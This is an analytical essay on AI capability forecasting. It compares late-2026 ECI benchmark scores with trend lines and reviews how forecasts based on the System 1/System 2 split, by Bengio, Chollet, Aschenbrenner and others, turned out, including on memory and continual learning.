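Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's September trend line for reasoning models, based on models released up to June, gives 167.9 for that date, with a 90% range up to 173.9. Fable 5.2 was therefore about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it, and at the upper edge of the 90% range.

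Epoch AI changed its method between September and November, so the comparison is fair only if the scales match. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, used the old method to give Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, a score of 166. They placed GPT-6 Astra above it, which is in line with Astra's later score of 169.

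The scales are thus close enough to say that Fable 5.2 was above the trend line, but not that it left the 90% range, because a change of one point would put it back inside. The top of the new scale may be less stable than the average suggests. The new method can't handle a perfect score, so it replaces 100% with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. The choice would affect the strongest models most, since they have the most perfect scores.

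Other evidence suggests that the improvement is real but uneven. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards, before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgement mainly on a test that requires the model to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the ECI on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that neither met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

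If later models confirm a second acceleration, it will need a different explanation from the first. Reasoning models had by then led the index for two years, so the arrival of slow thinking could not have caused it. Bogaart and colleagues mention one possible cause, AI's current contribution to AI research, but caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point.

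## How forecasts based on the split have fared

Before the first reasoning model, o1, appeared in September 2024, several people used the split to predict how and when slow thinking would arrive in AI. They didn't know how o1 would work, so their record is a better test of the split than an argument made in hindsight.

### Bengio's System 2 programme

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, based a research programme on the split. In a conference talk, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), he said that deep learning had concentrated on tasks that people do intuitively and unconsciously. He expected attention and reinforcement learning to lead to new network designs for System 2 tasks, such as reasoning, planning and working out causes. These designs would attend to a few concepts at a time, as he believed conscious thought does,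 and reuse what they had learned in new combinations.

In a short essay titled *Yoshua Bengio*, probably from the end of 2022, Bengio wrote that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap" between machines and people. For example, a network needs a huge amount of play to learn a new video game, while a person learns it quickly. He put his hopes in generative flow networks, which build an answer one piece at a time, but didn't think they were the only possibility.

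Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, a 2023 post, attributed the problem to using one network both to store knowledge of the world and to reason with it. Go has a few simple rules, but playing it well takes a very large network. They argued that a model's knowledge of the world should likewise be compact, that the part that reasons with it should be large, and that developers should eventually separate the two.

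Bengio was right that something besides larger training runs would matter, and reinforcement learning, which he mentioned in 2019, became a large part of it. The first reasoning models didn't need a separate store of knowledge. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from an ordinary base model without one. Bengio and Hu had come closer when they suggested that, in the short term, language models might learn to generate "an inner voice".

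The video-game gap has also closed on at least one test. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It expressed each game's mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it made up. This resembles the compact world model that Bengio and Hu wanted, though Astra built it while playing. Bengio gave no date beyond hoping for progress in the coming year, so nobody can score his timing.

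### Chollet before and after o3

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, created the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test that can't be passed by memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him on 11 June 2024 in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

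Chollet said that the field had all the tools for System 1 and "almost nothing for System 2", and he called the System 2 architecture "the hard part". He thought a language model could retrieve a stored solution but could rarely put together a new one. He expected progress from a hybrid that solved problems mainly by searching through small symbolic programs, with neural networks guiding the search. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% on ARC within a year.

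OpenAI's o3 did this six months later. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published on 20 December, Chollet reported scores of 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. He called this a "step-function increase" because the GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. He also wrote that OpenAI's o series had fixed language models' inability to recombine what they know.

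The result had two weaknesses as a refutation of Chollet's forecast. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and Chollet had warned in June that practice on similar puzzles could inflate a score. On the 100 private puzzles, the model also passed 80% only with 172 times as much computation as its cheaper setting used, at an estimated $4,560 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. But the extra computation added only 11.8 points, or about five for each tenfold increase, and the cheaper setting scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles. Even its 75.7% on the private puzzles, at a cost of $26 each, was far above anything Chollet had thought language models could do.

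Chollet interpreted o3 as a version of the hybrid he had predicted, because he thought it used a neural network to guide a search through possible chains of thought. He acknowledged that this was speculation. He also noted that o3's "programs" were written in ordinary language, so it couldn't run them to check that they worked, and that it relied on human-written examples of reasoning. R1-Zero soon showed that a model could learn to reason without such examples. Chollet was right that a bigger GPT-4 would not be enough, but he greatly overestimated how hard the missing part would be to build.

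His next forecast did better. He expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, so a score under 30% for the older o3 is plausible. His preferred method has also had some success. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies programs that repeatedly revise a solution to each puzzle as the main theme of that year's contest, though the best entry scored only 24%. In December 2026, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen had won the contest's first Grand Prize. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, credits that year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test.

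### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

In Situational Awareness (June 2024), Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model the planning and checking that long projects need. He expected this to lead, by the end of 2027, to an AI coworker that could independently complete a project worth weeks of human work. If models could use millions of tokens well, he expected them to do the equivalent of months of human work.

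He was right about the first step. Early reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute, and o1-preview came out three months after his forecast. But o1-preview barely beat the best non-reasoning model on METR's measure, and models became able to complete longer tasks gradually, as developers used far more reinforcement learning.

Aschenbrenner's deadline for the coworker is still a year away. Three months of full-time work is about 520 hours, which is 5.4 doublings beyond the 12-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, models will reach 520 hours in December 2027, 22 months after that release. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, so the date could fall anywhere between early 2027 and spring 2028. The forecast is therefore roughly on schedule, but a model with a three-month time horizon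 would still fail half of the tasks of that length, which is too unreliable for a coworker.

AI is further ahead in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks of points and lines. Solving it would take a person more than a few months. But on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, the two leading models still fell short of its standard for employees.

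### A forecast with numbers

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from 24 June 2024, asked whether language models could do what some people call "system II thinking", meaning careful, step-by-step reasoning in unfamiliar situations. The writer was unsure whether they could do it at all. If they couldn't, AGI would need at least one more breakthrough, and Aschenbrenner's straight-line projections would be misleading.

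The evidence for doubt included ARC and puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Models did badly on ordinary block puzzles and failed almost completely when researchers replaced the key words with unrelated ones, which suggested that their few successes came from familiar examples. Four months later the same writer published *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024). o1-preview had raised the best score from 57.6% to 97.8% on ordinary block puzzles, and from 4.3% to 52.8% on those with replaced words. On ARC, o1-preview scored 21.2%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 21% without any reasoning training, so the ARC result is weaker evidence for slow thinking.

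| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation reaches 85% with Python and repeated attempts | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that does so | 75% | 90% |
| The current design, with tools, can do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

The event in the top row more or less happened about six weeks after the update, when o3 scored 87.5%. The forecast referred to the public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit that this run greatly exceeded, so a strict judge might not count it. The writer had given the event a 20% chance, and a single miss at those odds doesn't show poor judgement. Because the estimates are numerical, readers can at least see how far one experiment moved them.

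A commenter on the update had once expected scaffolding, which is outside software that prompts a model through the steps of a problem, to produce System 2 thinking. The commenter had since concluded that this didn't work easily, because people rarely write down every step of their thinking, and that training like o1's was a better route. The commenter's median estimate for human-level reasoning on most problems was two years, or November 2026, possibly still without the ability to learn a new job while doing it. That forecast has held up well in mathematics and programming.

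### The same split, opposite forecasts

All these forecasters thought that slow thinking was important and that language models lacked it, or might lack it, but they disagreed about almost everything else.

| Forecaster | Expected route | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2019 to 2023 | New network designs, then separate knowledge and inference | No date |
| Chollet, June 2024 | Search through symbolic programs, guided by neural networks | Hard, with 80% on ARC unlikely within a year |
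| Patel's friends, June 2024 | Reinforcement learning that favours reasoning with correct results | Within a couple of years |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Perhaps a small amount of reinforcement learning | By the end of 2027 |
| The commenter, November 2024 | Training, scaffolding or both | About two years |

The friends whose view Patel put to Chollet came closest to predicting the method. They described almost exactly how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, by rewarding attempts that end in the right answer. They thought this would be fairly easy because a large model already has the knowledge and only needs a more deliberate way to use it. Chollet agreed that models had the knowledge and lacked a deliberate way to use it, but he concluded that the hard part was still to come.

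The split can't settle that disagreement, because it has no implications for how hard slow thinking is to build and is therefore consistent with every row of the table. The better forecasts relied on a view about what reinforcement learning could do with a model that already succeeds sometimes. Someone with early results from such training could have predicted o1 without any theory of human thinking.

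### Forecasts that did not use the split

Extrapolating the old trend gave forecasts that were too low. At the old pace of METR's time horizons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 19 minutes in June 2024 would have grown to a little under two hours by November 2025, when Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours. The split would have given a trend forecaster a reason to expect faster progress, but no estimate of how much faster. Aschenbrenner's guess of three extra years of progress is close to the actual lead over the old ECI trend, which was about 3.2 years after two years. But most of that lead came from a faster pace, whereas the argument from the split implies a one-time jump.

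The split might have helped more with an earlier forecast, which was too low. In August 2021, professional forecasters estimated how well models would do on the MATH competition problems by June 2022. According to Situational Awareness, the best score rose from about 5% to 50%, above their range. Google's Minerva got that score by writing out its working and taking a majority vote over its answers, and a third of the score came from the vote. A forecaster who took slow thinking seriously in 2021 would have had reason to allow for a much higher score, even before anyone had published chain-of-thought prompting.

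Forecasting platforms barely reacted to the first reasoning models. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025) reports that when OpenAI announced o3, Metaculus's forecast for strong AGI moved one year closer, to mid-2031, and Manifold's moved from 2030 to 2029. Both had been fluctuating anyway. The essay suggests that forecasters may already have allowed for something like o1, since chain of thought was not new. If so, adjusting their forecasts for the split would have counted the same progress twice.

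A one-year change fits a level shift of about a year. A lasting change of pace would have moved the date much further. At the end of 2024, a forecast of mid-2032 left seven and a half years to go, and doubling the pace would have cut that to under four, bringing AGI into 2028. The comment attributed to Gwern under the same essay raised the possibility that o1-style training was "one weird trick" that would raise benchmark scores once before normal progress resumed. Two years of faster progress count against that. The date of AGI is still unknown, so we can't yet say whether the platforms reacted too little.

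In May 2025 Epoch AI warned that gains from reasoning could slow within a year. It argued that developers could keep increasing reinforcement learning about tenfold every few months only while it was a small part of training. The ECI has shown no slowdown. Reinforcement learning may have slowed as predicted while other improvements made up for it. The split would not have helped with this forecast, because it sets no limit on how much slow thinking can improve or how much that costs.

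### Memory, learning and "System 3"

People now often make the same kind of argument about other abilities, such as memory, insight and learning on the job. The argument is that great human achievements depend on the ability and models lack it, so adding it will make their capabilities jump. Aschenbrenner's list of what held models back in 2024 already included long-term memory and background knowledge of a particular company, along with thinking before speaking.

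The April 2025 Educating Silicon blog post *System 3 thinking* applies the argument to insight. Its example is struggling with a problem for days, then finding the answer while walking the dog. The post considers whether this is just a long, unconscious chain of thought, or reasoning in a network's internal numbers instead of words. It argues that insight probably has no mechanism of its own, since evolution would be unlikely to produce a complicated system that people rarely use. It favours continual learning as the explanation, because a brain keeps changing its connections, whereas developers normally freeze a model's parameters when training ends.

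The psychological evidence here is weaker than for System 2. Researchers have studied how setting a problem aside can help people solve it, but the post relies heavily on introspection, and its writer is unsure whether every adult thinks this way. The engineering forecast is more careful. Continual learning requires computing how to adjust every parameter, and much of the hardware that serves models isn't built for that. Updates could also damage old skills, and safety tests cover a fixed version of a model. The writer therefore expected developers to begin with temporary copies that train on one problem and are then deleted. The adaptive systems in the 2026 ARC contest fit that expectation, at least outside commercial products.

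The post also said System 3 might be needed for human-level performance on the hardest problems. GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. If it ran with fixed parameters, as commercial models normally do, solving at least one such problem didn't require continual learning.

Memory has had a more direct test. Soon after ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In July, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's scores by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with this setup, while no leading model had passed the first level with the official one. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with both setups.

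| Reasoning effort | Keeps only the notes it chooses | Keeps its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

This comes close to switching a faculty on and off in one model, and the effect is large. Keeping the reasoning also cut the cost at high effort by more than half. More thinking partly made up for the poorer memory. It added 24 points in the middle column but none in the last, where scores were already near the maximum.

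A forecaster who blamed the low scores in spring on missing memory would have been mostly wrong. By September, Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes, so ordinary improvement between models probably did more than the change in memory. The test covers memory only within a single game, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model learned from months of work.

### What would make the next forecast better founded

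A forecast about continual learning should start with the same kind of on-off test. An early example comes from Jack Cole's ARC system, which adjusted a small language model's parameters separately for each puzzle. It scored about 35%, and Chollet told Patel that such systems got only 1% or 2% without this step. But o3 later scored far higher, apparently by reasoning at length instead of retraining itself for each puzzle. A useful test therefore has to compare learning with the best other use of the same compute, such as longer reasoning or better notes.

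Researchers should repeat the test on several generations of models. If the gap between learning and note-taking shrinks from one generation to the next, ordinary progress is already supplying much of the benefit, and the existing trend includes it. If the gap stays the same or grows, an extra gain is more likely. They should also test several amounts of learning, such as an hour, a day and a week of experience. If each step up adds a little, a gradual rise is more likely than a jump. They could then express the gain in years of progress by converting it into an equivalent increase in training compute.

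None of this is enough to predict when a capability jump will happen. To do that, a forecaster also needs a working prototype, its cost, and evidence that it doesn't damage the model's other skills. In June 2024 the public had seen chain-of-thought prompting but no large language model trained at scale to reason for thousands of tokens, so informed people could disagree widely about timing.

Forecasters should also state the tasks, date and probability in advance. For example, they might give a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a model that updates its parameters during a month-long software project will complete at least ten percentage points more of its tasks than an otherwise identical model that only takes notes. Anyone could check that forecast, and forecasters would give different probabilities depending on how hard they expected continual learning to be.
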